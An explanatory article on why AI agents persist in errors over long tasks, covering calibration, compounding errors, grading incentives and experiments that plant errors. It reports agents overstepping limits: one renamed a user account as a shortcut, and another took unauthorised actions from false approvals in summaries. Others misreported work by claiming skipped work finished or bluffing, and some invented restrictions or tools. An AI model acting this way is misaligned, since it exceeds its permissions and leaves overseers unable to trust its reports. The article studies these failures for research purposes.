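# Hallucination and overconfidence in AI agents: why errors persist over long tasks, and whether limits on autonomy help

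## What it means for an agent to persist in an error

Hallucination is language model output that reads plausibly but has no support in the facts or in the material the model received. Overconfidence is the amount by which a stated chance of success exceeds the actual success rate. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. In a chat, a person reads each answer as it arrives, but an agent sometimes runs for hundreds of steps with nobody reading along. Every later step can depend on an early mistake, which may still be uncorrected when the agent reports that the work is finished. Developers have tried two broad remedies: making the agent review its own work, and autonomy restriction, which limits what the agent may do, or how long it may run, without a check or permission.

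A run from a simulated office shows how such a mistake can persist. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 175 office tasks at an imaginary software firm with its own chat system, code host and file store, where language models play the colleagues. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of failed runs, describes one of the released runs. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a code repository was, copy the repository and start a server. It had administrator rights in the chat system and used them to rename the account it was using to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. Of the agent's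 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent.

Xu and colleagues describe what looks like the same episode. In their account, the agent could not find the right person to ask, so it renamed another user to create a fake shortcut past the hard part of the task. Both accounts describe the same manoeuvre, though they differ on whose name changed. The benchmark's published results cover models from 2024 and 2025, the best of which, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks. The run helps explain how an agent can fail, but it doesn't show how often current agents fail this way.

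According to Wang and colleagues, the failure began with the agent's bad choice to rename an account when it could have searched the staff directory. A choice can be bad even if every belief behind it is true, and the agent could have renamed the account without being wrong about what it was doing.

From the message onward, the agent acted on the false belief that Alex had received its question. Two later observations showed evidence against this belief, and the agent acted on neither. Given the belief, its conduct was sensible, since people normally wait for a reply after asking a colleague something.

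Confidence comes in degrees, and it can be misplaced even when the belief is true. An agent that gives its belief a 55% chance of being true has much more reason to check it than one that gives it 99%. An agent that waits for eighty-one turns may be very confident, or it may have no idea what else to try. To measure confidence, a researcher needs the agent to state a probability that can be compared with results.

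An agent can also make a false report. "Still waiting for a reply" misled anyone who read it, but it followed from what the agent believed. An overclaim is a narrower fault, in which the agent reports work that its own log shows it did not do. The agent would have overclaimed if it had ended the task by saying it had copied the repository. These faults need different fixes. Comparing the final report with the log catches an overclaim, but it doesn't help when the agent makes a bad choice and reports it honestly.

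### The loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text (some models also take images or video). The text it can see when it produces its next step is its context. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), a model becomes an agent only when surrounding software, the harness, gives it at least a memory to carry information between calls and tools to act with. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines the harness by four parts: the agent loop, an interface to tools, management of the context, and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. The harness also determines when checks run and when the work may stop (*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, 2026). An agent's behaviour therefore always depends on both the model and the harness. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), an update to the harness can change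 which tools are available or how the loop ends without changing the model. A failure rate measured with one harness may therefore not hold for another.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the request and the result to the prompt, and calls the model again. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so whatever the model wrote at step three is still in the prompt at step thirty, in the same form as the results the tools returned.

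Two details of this design can affect whether errors persist. First, the context has a maximum size, so once a conversation passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that stands in for the original. Such compression can drop an error or entrench it, and Wang and colleagues warn of summaries that turn "not checked" into "verified". Second, the loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user. Bolin's example is a message saying that the agent has added the file the user asked for. In this basic loop, the message ends the turn whether or not the file exists, so confirming that it does requires a further check.

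The full record of a run, with its reasoning, actions and observations in order, is the trajectory. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, write the loop that produces it in terms of a belief state $b_t$, the agent's picture of its surroundings at step $t$. The agent cannot see the true state of the world $s_t$ directly. Leaving out some intermediate steps, with $g$ for the goal, the loop runs:

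$$p_t = \Phi(b_t, g), \qquad a_t = E(b_t, p_t)$$

$$o_{t+1} = Z(s_{t+1}, b_t, a_t), \qquad b_{t+1} = L_B(b_t, o_{t+1}, \ldots)$$

The agent forms a plan $p_t$ from its belief and its goal, turns the plan into an action $a_t$, receives an observation $o_{t+1}$, and updates its belief from it. The dots stand for the other inputs to the update: the agent's memory, the action it has just taken and any feedback. The current belief appears on the right-hand side of every equation, including the one for what the agent perceives. New evidence can still correct a false $b_t$, but only through an update that also depends on $b_t$.

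Wang and colleagues apply terms from the engineering of dependable systems to agents. A fault is a possible cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure occurs when the system does not deliver what it was supposed to. An agent that sends a malformed command, reads the error message and corrects the command has recovered from its error before any failure. An agent persists in an error when the deviation stays in its state and later steps continue to use it. In the Alex Turner run, the deviation was in both the agent's belief and the company's user directory, so restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would have corrected only the belief.

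### Agent hallucination

An agent hallucination is a statement or action that the agent's instructions, history or observations do not support. This definition follows *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which sorts hallucinated actions by whether they are unfaithful to the task, the record of what the agent has already done, or what the environment currently shows. In one of its cases, also from TheAgentCompany, an agent had to write to several colleagues about invalid passwords. After finishing with Mike Chen, it tried to open a conversation with Mark Johnson, but it formatted the click command incorrectly and Mike's conversation stayed open. The agent carried on as though the conversation had changed and sent Mark's password details to Mike.

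That example contains two kinds of mistake. The malformed click was a wrong action but not a hallucination, because it came from ignorance of how the web interface worked. The message was a hallucination, because the screen showed whose conversation was open. Zhang and colleagues stress this distinction because a more knowledgeable model would make fewer mistakes of ignorance but might still act against the evidence in its context.

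A checker can compare a chatbot's claim about a historical date with an encyclopedia, but judging an agent's action requires the context the agent had, such as which chat window was open. A chatbot's error also ends with the reply unless the conversation continues. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent's error can arise in planning, perception or memory, then pass through several steps and affect the world before anyone sees an output.

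Other researchers define hallucination differently, and the definition affects any count of hallucinations. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labels a trajectory hallucinated if its final answer differs from the correct one, and defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the answer right. This usefully ties the label to consequences, but it also counts a simple arithmetic slip as hallucination and misses an invented fact that didn't affect the result. The Alex Turner run would not enter the data, because Liu and colleagues exclude runs that stop without an answer. Identifying the responsible step is partly a matter of judgement, even with a correct solution to compare against. Annotators initially agreed on whether a run was hallucinated in 98.9% of cases, and on which step was responsible in 77.9%.

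Lin and colleagues describe agent hallucinations as driven by overconfident behaviour, which includes a cause in the definition. Experiments should determine whether overconfidence produces unsupported actions, and they can do so only if researchers measure the two separately.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, says before each one that it has an 80% chance of success, and succeeds at four. It is overconfident by 40 percentage points, the difference between its average stated confidence (80%) and its success rate (40%). Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so this agent is poorly calibrated.

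Discrimination is a separate property, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. It is usually measured by the AUROC, which *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) explains as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Our agent's four successes and six failures make 24 success-failure pairs. The agent gave the same confidence every time, so all 24 pairs are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 12/24, or 0.5, the same as guessing would achieve.

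Suppose a second agent reports 95% confidence before each of the four tasks it completes and 70% before each of the six it fails. Its average confidence is still 80% and its overconfidence still 40 points, but every success now ranks above every failure, so the AUROC is 1. A supervisor who learned to treat 70% as a warning could identify every failure in advance. The first agent's figures don't make this possible. Changing them all to 40% would make that agent perfectly calibrated on these ten tasks, but the supervisor still couldn't use them to decide which task to inspect.

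*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that developers can often repair calibration by rescaling a model's confidence scores, whereas improving discrimination typically requires changing the model or its training. A rule such as "proceed if confident, otherwise ask" depends on discrimination. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) notes that if an agent has none, its confidence score carries no information.

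Neither quantity is a fixed trait of a model. In the atlas, which covers 33 models answering multiple-choice questions, one model with an overall AUROC of 0.712 reached 0.889 on applied subjects but 0.485, about chance, on natural science. How researchers obtain the confidence figure also matters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a percentage the model writes out and a probability computed from its output tokens measure different things. Results from the two methods therefore need to be interpreted separately.

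### Kinds of autonomy restriction

Autonomy restrictions differ in who or what stops the agent and when. The table relates the main kinds to the Alex Turner run. Its last column is a judgement about what each could have affected, since nobody has rerun the task with these controls.

| Restriction | How it works | What it could have done in the Alex Turner run |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The harness blocks tools, files or services outside an allowed set | Stopped the renaming, if the set excluded user administration |
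| Approval before an action | The agent proposes an action and a person allows or refuses it | Put the renaming in front of a person before it took effect |
| Escalation | The agent hands a decision to a person | Led the agent to ask how to find Alex, if it recognised that it was stuck |
| Step or time limit | The harness ends or pauses the run after a set amount of work | Cut short the waiting, with the account already renamed |
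| Independent check | A test, another model or a person examines the work | Shown that the message had gone to someone else |

Permissions and approval act before an action takes effect. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of controls, tests and models that judge the work only detect problems, and something else has to act on what they find. A human reviewer can also veto an action or escalate it. Restrictions can also work together. Progent, a permission system in that comparison, checks each tool call against explicit rules. It can narrow an agent's privileges automatically but needs approval to widen them.

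Escalation differs somewhat from the other limits because it usually relies on the agent to judge when it needs help. An agent that cannot tell which of its decisions are likely to be wrong will hand over the wrong ones. A rule that every change to a user account needs approval doesn't depend on that judgement, but it also interrupts a person for harmless changes. All of these limits can leave work undone, so a run that stops safely may still have failed at its task.

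Much also depends on whether software enforces the limit or it only appears in the model's instructions. Codex does both. Bolin describes a message near the start of each conversation that lists the folders the model may write to and gives instructions on when to ask the user before running a command. Codex also runs commands in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what they can touch. The sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own guardrails, so an agent can be under strict limits when it uses the command tool and have none when it uses another.

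### Self-review and introspection

When an agent looks back over what it has done, people often call it introspection, a word that covers two different things. One is forced self-review, a required step in which the agent examines or criticises its own work. For example, it may have to list what it has verified, and how, before closing a task. The agent reviews the text of its trajectory, or whatever part of it remains in the context. A second model with the same text could carry out the same review, and might do it better or worse.

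Introspection, strictly defined, is access to one's own internal states. A language model's internal states are the numerical activations in its network, most of which never appear in the text. A model introspects if what it says about itself depends on those states and therefore gives a reader information that isn't in the trajectory. There is some evidence of this for confidence. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* cites work suggesting that a model's stated confidence reflects a distinct internal evaluation, and other work that finds different internal patterns for questions a model can and cannot answer. Such a signal might help an agent judge its chances of success, but it would not by itself let the agent explain why it took a particular step.

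A model can have one of these abilities without the other. It might have an accurate internal signal of doubt but never check its log, or it might review its log carefully with no access to its activations. A careful reading of the log could have been enough for the agent waiting on Alex Turner, because two of its own observations already contained evidence against its belief.

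## Why theory predicts that errors last

There are three arguments that an agent's errors will often last to the end of a task. The first is that a small chance of error at each step becomes a large chance of at least one error over many steps. The other two are that training can reward a model for guessing when it doesn't know, and for making unfinished work look complete. Researchers have tested some of the assumptions behind each argument, and not all of them hold.

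### Compounding and recovery

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing $t$ steps without error is then $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to give the horizon $H_s$, the length of task that the agent completes with probability $s$:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

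An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, because $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.99 \approx 69$. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing 693. The two agents would differ by less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but the second can complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

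Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an aid to intuition, and their experiments show where it fails. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of several common words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Even so, the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had its chance of a flawless run fall below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that would not have happened until turn 69. Accuracy per step fell as the run went on, partly because models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors, an effect called self-conditioning.

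So the assumption of constant accuracy was too generous for those models. Models that reason at length before answering did far better. GPT-5 could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, while Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, could execute 432. If accuracy were constant, those lengths would correspond to about one error in 3,000 steps and one in 600. These models all date from 2025, and the task length at which compounding errors become a problem has probably changed a good deal since.

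The assumption that the agent never recovers matters more for persistence, because a compounding formula that assumes errors last cannot explain why they do. This assumption nearly holds in the running-total task, where one mistake leaves every later total wrong unless another mistake happens to cancel it. But an agent with tools often gets a chance to correct its mistake, for example when a command returns an error message or a test fails.

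A small extension of the arithmetic allows for this. Let $e$ be the chance that an agent on the right track goes wrong at a given step, and $r$ the chance that an agent in error gets back on track. If $x_t$ is the share of runs in error at step $t$, then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-r)\,x_t + e\,(1-x_t)$$

The share of runs that are off track stops changing when as many runs recover as go wrong at each step, so $r x = e(1-x)$. This gives a long-run share of $e/(e+r)$. The table shows this share for an agent that starts on track and goes wrong at 2% of steps.

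| Recovery rate per step | Average length of an error | Long-run share of steps in error | Chance of being on track at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure compounding) | never ends | 100% | 13% |
| 0.02 | 50 steps | 50% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 5 steps | 9% | 91% |

These rates are hypothetical. They show that an error rate alone doesn't determine the long-run share, since all three agents go wrong equally often when they are on track. The share depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so making recovery ten times as likely has the same effect on it as making errors ten times as rare.

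A single recovery rate is also a simplification. An agent will usually recover from a malformed command, because it sees the error message at the next step. A false belief may last much longer if nothing the agent sees contradicts it, and an agent that interprets new evidence in light of its current belief may become less likely to recover over time. Some errors are irreversible even if the agent recovers. An agent that sends password details to the wrong colleague at step 40 can be back on track by step 100, but the details have still been disclosed.

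Both arguments about training suggest why recovery is sometimes slow. A model that states a guess as fact gives later steps no sign that the guess needs checking. If the model presents incomplete work as complete, the loop ends and perhaps nobody checks the work again.

### Grading that rewards a guess

The model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, all wrong, when asked three times for the researcher Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this example to introduce a two-part argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

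The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

The second part of the argument is about why models often guess instead of saying "I don't know", which would avoid such errors. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that gives its best guess a probability $c$ of being right has an expected score of $c$ if it guesses and zero if it abstains, so guessing is better unless the model is certain that the guess is wrong. A developer who selects models by these scores will favour one that always guesses over an otherwise identical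 one that admits uncertainty.

A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive. Suppose that the tester wants answers only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. Guessing then beats abstaining only if

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad c > t$$

A confidence threshold of 50% calls for a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, 75% for three points (Kalai and colleagues print two, which doesn't match their formula), and 90% for nine. Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state the threshold in the instructions and to add it to established benchmarks. They think a separate hallucination test would help less as long as developers compete on scores that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

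One of the nine was SWE-bench, which grades software patches by whether they pass a set of tests. An agent that reports it is stuck scores zero, the same as one that submits a broken patch, so it is better off submitting a doubtful patch that might pass. Kalai and colleagues point out that access to search doesn't remove the problem, because the grading still favours a guess whenever the search fails.

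The mathematics shows which answer scores best, but not what a model learns. The argument can explain how real models behave only if developers train them towards scores of this kind and the habit carries over from tests to ordinary use. Both seem plausible, but they are empirical claims.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, test how such incentives work in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In one experiment, a small model earned a reward $r$ for a correct answer to a school mathematics problem and a smaller sure reward $b$ for "I don't know". If the model is right with probability $p$ when it answers, answering earns more on average when $pr > b$. The outcome of training roughly followed this rule. When $b$ was high enough, the model ended up answering at most a fifth of the problems, although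 before training it had been right about 70% of the time when it answered. A model that used its confidence on each problem to decide whether to answer would presumably have kept answering the easy ones. Rewarding abstention changes behaviour, but too high a reward can make a model abstain on problems it could solve.

### Reinforcement learning and invented tools

An agent's guess can be an action. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) measured how often models invent or misuse tools when they have no way to do what the user asks. They wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. In one setting the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response in both was to say that the request was impossible, and a second model judged whether the first had done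 so.

Yin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on tasks that involve tools. When no tools were available, the model hallucinated in 34.8% of cases before training and 90.2% after training that required it to write out its reasoning before acting. Training with the same data and reward but no reasoning step raised the rate to only 41.4%. When an irrelevant tool was available, the rate was 54.7% before training, 100% after training with reasoning and 63.6% after training without it.

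Training on mathematics problems alone also made the model invent tools more often, so too much practice with tools does not fully explain the increase. The model still followed instructions almost as well as before, with its scores falling by less than three points. Its score on a separate test of correct tool use rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, even as it became much more likely to invent tools.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the rise in hallucination is associated more with reasoning than with reinforcement learning in general. But the model that reasoned also learned more from its training. Its task reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the reward of the model that didn't reason reached 0.28. Some of the difference in hallucination may therefore reflect how much training changed each model, rather than whether it reasoned before acting. Results from Qwen3, a newer model family, also suggest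 that reasoning has a smaller effect. With no tools available, turning on reasoning mode raised the hallucination rate from 4.1% to 5.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.1% to 8.8% in the 32-billion-parameter model. When offered an irrelevant tool, though, both models still hallucinated in more than half of cases.

The habit was hard to remove once training had produced it. An instruction to use only the tools provided lowered the rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest responses lowered it to 55.8%, but also reduced the task reward from 0.45 to 0.34. The models were small ones from 2024 and 2025. Each test covered a single step, so the experiment cannot show whether an agent would notice a few steps later that it had invented a tool.

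### How much leading models differ

If guessing were an unavoidable result of how developers build language models, the best current models should all do it to a similar degree. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the model-comparison firm Artificial Analysis, offers a way to check this. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, not how often it lacks the answer. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on all the rest has a rate of 100%.

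Rates vary very widely between models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest in October 2026, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had rates of 59% and 55% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

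Carbon and Opus 5.5 also illustrate the argument about grading. The benchmark's net score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, the penalty Kalai and colleagues attach to a 50% threshold. Carbon scored 54 and Opus 5.5 scored 48. Combined with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Opus 5.5 answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly, compared with 59% and 5% for Carbon. Opus 5.5 would have scored higher under right-or-wrong grading, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

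Rates can also change quickly within one company. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was higher, at 59%, but the two figures may not be comparable because Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions from the benchmark in the meantime.

Capable models evidently don't have to guess often. It is less clear why some guess more than others, because the scores don't show how each developer trained its models. Grading has also begun to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* bases 5% of the firm's overall model ranking on a low hallucination rate and 10% on accuracy on the same questions. That is a modest incentive. The benchmark also consists of single factual questions, so a model that declines to guess there may still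 act on a guess halfway through a long task.

### Training that rewards looking finished

A guess involves something the model doesn't know, but some false reports by agents concern things they apparently could have known, such as whether they had finished the work. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes this pattern in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and, less severely, Opus 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, the models skipped parts, typically the harder ones, and then reported that they had finished. When Greenblatt asked whether they had completed all the instructions, they usually said at once that they hadn't.

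Greenblatt calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking". The agent behaves as though it were trying to appear successful. He proposes that the tendency comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check. If the grader cannot easily tell whether the work is complete, an answer that omits the difficult part without saying so may score better than one that attempts it and visibly fails. He expects this is the cause but hasn't shown it. His evidence comes mainly from using the models himself on work that was unusually long and hard to verify. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) has since measured such false reports under controlled conditions, but measuring how often they occur doesn't identify the cause.

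*OPD Before RL* (2026) gives direct evidence that graders sometimes reward a model for claiming to have done the work when it hasn't. The study followed one model's answers as it was trained against a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model applies to each answer. Over the course of training, the model increasingly asserted that its answers met the rubric, even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. The judge could still give these answers high scores. To measure the effect, the researchers had a judge regrade the suspect answers, with instructions to give no credit for such assertions alone and to quote supporting text for each criterion it marked as met.

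Bottman and Oblomkov show when a reward of this kind teaches a model to bluff. Their models labeled short Python programs correct or buggy. The label "buggy" earned a reward only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. The label "correct" always earned a reward, since no finite set of tests can prove a program correct. Before training, one model found a failing input for 73.5% of the buggy programs it flagged. If both rewards were 1, flagging a buggy program would therefore have earned it 0.735 on average, while calling the program correct would have earned 1. Flagging the program earns more on average only if the reward for a proven bug is more than about 1.36 times the reward for "correct".

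The training runs largely matched this prediction. No run ended in bluffing when honesty earned more reward on average, but runs in which it earned much less did. When honesty earned slightly less, the model still stayed honest in some runs of a related logic task, because practice made its honest attempts succeed more often. Rewarding honesty too much caused a different error. When an honest attempt earned three times as much as a bluff on average, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

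After one of the logic models had learned to bluff, a simple classifier could still recover the true answer from its internal activations. Training had changed the model's answers without erasing the information, which is consistent with Claude admitting to unfinished work when Greenblatt asked. But the models were small, and Bottman and Oblomkov designed the reward to favor bluffing.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides evidence from a much larger model, OpenAI's o3. The researchers took versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set swapped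 the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. During training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it believed the grader would reward. Across 14 coding evaluations, its average tendency to follow the grader's supposed preference also grew, while its sensitivity to users' preferences relative to developers' changed little.

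This experiment supports part of Greenblatt's account, but it doesn't show that o3's real graders rewarded false reports. The researchers supplied the belief about the grader, and safety training might have weakened the effect in the version that OpenAI released. The claim that flawed grading caused the behaviour Greenblatt saw in Claude is still conjecture. He notes that Opus 4.5 often reported that it was finished just before its context filled up, as if to avoid running out of space, which may also have contributed. A stronger test would train two copies of the same agent on the same long tasks, grade one on its final report and the other on its log, and compare how often each reported unfinished work as complete.

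A misleading report can make an error outlast the run that produced it. Greenblatt found that agents continuing a project often failed to flag cheating by earlier agents, and he thinks this was partly because the earlier write-ups had convinced them. Separate reviewers also sometimes accepted false accounts, occasionally even after he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. In April he gave a 70% chance that the problems he described would shrink greatly within a year, but he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work that even experts struggle to check.

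## Experiments that plant an error or a choice and watch what follows

When an agent makes one mistake early in a run and several more later, the first may have caused the others, or the task may have been hard throughout. Experimenters can rarely tell which from the record of the run, but they can find out by planting the mistake. They have one copy of the model continue from a history that contains an error and another from the same history without it, so a consistent difference in what the copies do next comes from the error. The same method works for choices, because experimenters can tell a model that it has already made one.

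### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues used this method to find out why accuracy fell during their running-total task. One possible cause is length, because the context grows with every turn and models tend to do worse on long inputs whatever those contain. Another is that the context fills up with the model's own wrong answers. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format and controlled how many were wrong. If every past answer is correct, a drop in accuracy between the first turn and turn 100 points to length. If accuracy at turn 100 falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the errors must be causing the additional drop, because the length of the history hasn't changed.

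Both effects appeared. Smaller models lost some accuracy by turn 100 even with a flawless history, and they lost more as the error rate in the history rose. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a planted error didn't automatically make the next turn wrong. The models made new mistakes on steps they more often got right after a clean history.

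The larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the planted error rate rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because training teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of the text in front of it, and a transcript full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at that, which may be why size doesn't help with this problem. A 2023 paper by Muru Zhang and colleagues had already described how language model hallucinations can "snowball".

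Two remedies worked. The first was thinking mode, in which Qwen3 models reason at length before they answer. At turn 100, these models were as accurate after a history of nothing but wrong answers as after a correct one. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers, which may be the whole explanation. The second remedy was to show the model only its most recent turns. The shorter the window, the longer the model stayed accurate. A short window suits a running total, where only the latest figure matters. But an agent that saw only its last few steps would lose its earlier findings, including any evidence that it had gone wrong.

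Prompting helped less. When the researchers asked Gemma 3 models, which have no thinking mode, to reason step by step, accuracy still fell as errors in the history increased. They also told models to recheck the previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma 3 did better for the first turns, but the checks used up its context sooner, and its accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

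### A wrong count that stays wrong

Self-conditioning concerns new errors, but a single old error can also persist unchanged. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off. At each of 400 steps, the model received a record and replied with the number of records so far, the record's code, the sum of two numbers and a copied token. If it had seen the code before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

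Left alone, the model made no counting error in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's answers, at about step 100, before the answer entered the history. In all 20 runs the model continued from the false number, and its count was still exactly 10 too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. In another 20 runs, each later message included a reminder of the correct count, and the model returned to the right number within two steps every time.

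Sinha and colleagues' scoring would mark the steps after the planted error as correct, since the model added one each time. Continuing from the last number was also reasonable, because the task asked the model to carry the count forward. The two experiments therefore concern different rates. Self-conditioning raises the rate at which a run goes wrong, whereas in the planted count, the recovery rate was zero until the model received correct information from outside.

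Text unrelated to the count could also make it fail. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant prose and codes before each step, the count failed in all 20 runs, and on one of the two machines used for the experiment 63% of all counts were wrong. The codes and sums stayed about as accurate as before. Inserting a list of the codes already seen helped the model recognise duplicates, but made the count fail in every run. This matters for agents because harnesses often insert retrieved documents or stored notes before a step, although Serval tested only one model in this way.

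Repeating the correct count protected against the interference. Over 200 steps, the irrelevant text broke the count in 15 of 20 runs. When an exact reminder followed the text at every step, no run failed. Neutral text of the same length didn't help, and 19 of 20 runs failed. Another 15 runs received a single reminder just after the first error. Five never recovered, four recovered and stayed correct, four recovered and later relapsed, one was right only briefly, and one ended too soon to judge.

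The software that generated these reminders always had the correct answer. A harness can supply the correct count of records or list of changed files, but it usually has no correct diagnosis of a bug to compare with the agent's.

### Guesses that become rules

After a harness compresses a long run into a summary, the agent reads its earlier conclusions without the evidence behind them. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied how such summaries affect permissions. Agents worked on synthetic office and coding tasks, each with a ledger recording which actions the agent could take freely, which needed someone's approval and which were forbidden. Partway through, the agent wrote a summary and the harness deleted the history. A successor agent, normally running the same model, then continued from the summary without seeing the original request.

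On held-out tasks, 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b contained a restriction that the record didn't support. False approvals appeared in 0.1% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss-20b's. These rates are probably too low, because the two AI readers judged only the summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged. Human readers who checked a sample also found unsupported statements more often than the AI readers did.

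Many of the restrictions began as guesses. In 46 of 64 cases from the tasks used to develop the experiment, the agent had linked the action with approval in its earlier reasoning, often tentatively, as in "Before publishing, I might need approval." The summary could then omit the doubt. One listed requesting approval to publish on an internal wiki as the next step, although publishing there needed no approval.

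Chu tested whether such sentences affected the successor by restoring each task to the moment of the summary and running the successor four times with the original text and four times with the unsupported sentence replaced by filler. In one task, a colleague had approved renaming a folder and withdrawn the approval two steps later, but the summary still reported the approval. The successor renamed the folder in two of four runs with the original summary and in none with the filler. Across two sets of replays, removing false approvals cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs. Chu combined those sets after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller fall, from 17 to 11 of 48. Successors that received the full history instead of the summary took no unauthorised action in the 120 runs.

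The evidence on invented restrictions is weaker. In the development tasks, the successor asked for confirmation in 98% of runs with the restrictions and 59% after they were removed. In the held-out tasks, Chu's pre-specified comparison found no reliable effect. The successor asked in 126 of 148 runs before the removal and 119 after it. Most of the held-out restrictions had arisen after the agent asked for approval to act on the wrong target and the system refused. Removing the false restriction gave the successor no information about the right target. Stating the true permission, including the target, reduced requests to 43 of 148 runs. In the planted-count experiment, too, supplying correct information had a larger effect than removing the error.

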